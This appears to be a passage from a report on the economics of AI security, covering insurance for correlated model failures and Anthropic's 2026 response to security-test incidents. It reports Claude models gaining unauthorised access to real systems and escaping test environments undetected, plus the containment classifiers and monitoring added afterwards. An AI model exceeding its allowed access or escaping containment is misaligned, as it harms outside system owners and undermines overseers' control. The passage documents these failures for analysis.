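Insurers could also encourage defences by charging well-protected companies less, but they need to know how often attacks succeed, and they cannot learn this from the incident databases. Shared models also make losses harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $500,000 loss. If the attacks are independent, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year, usually between 11 and 29, and a yearly payout of around $10 million. If all 1,000 companies rely on the same model and one flaw exposes them all, the average yearly payout is still $10 million, but the insurer would pay nothing in most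 years and $500 million about once every 50 years. It would have to hold far more money in reserve and charge higher premiums, or exclude such losses from the policy.

### What changed after the summer of 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and an outside tester's environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Nobody had attacked the models, but the incidents show how a failure that harms outsiders affects an AI company's spending on security.

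Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, describes the response. The company paused external cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training. It added a classifier that detects a model trying to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default, confirm that it is off before every evaluation and tell the model what it should not do. In the July incidents, the testers had told Claude it had no internet access, which may have led it to doubt that the systems it reached were real.

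Some of the most expensive measures came earlier. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes the transfer of 150 product engineers to security as part of the response. Anthropic says the transfer was part of a programme that began in early April, when the company judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Assuming each engineer costs $400,000 a year, 150 engineers would cost $15 million for three months. The programme also reduced the number of accounts with access to model parameters and blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, both of which make weight theft harder. Anthropic was therefore already spending heavily because it expected losses, but it says this work had missed evaluations run by third parties.

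Anthropic confirms that it began the investigation that found the July incidents because OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. Its own monitoring had not found them. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, the earliest incident had gone undetected since April, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. This is good evidence that disclosing a failure can help other companies find their own.

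In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These are the company's own accounts, and it was still planning an independent review with the research organisation METR when it published the August statement. Most of the new measures are meant to contain and monitor models, and would do little to help them resist poisoning or adversarial examples.

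Few companies would react as Anthropic did, because it faced questions from Congress and the press and had enough staff to move 150 engineers at once. A retailer whose recommendation model has been poisoned may see only a dip in sales, blame the season and never look at the training data.
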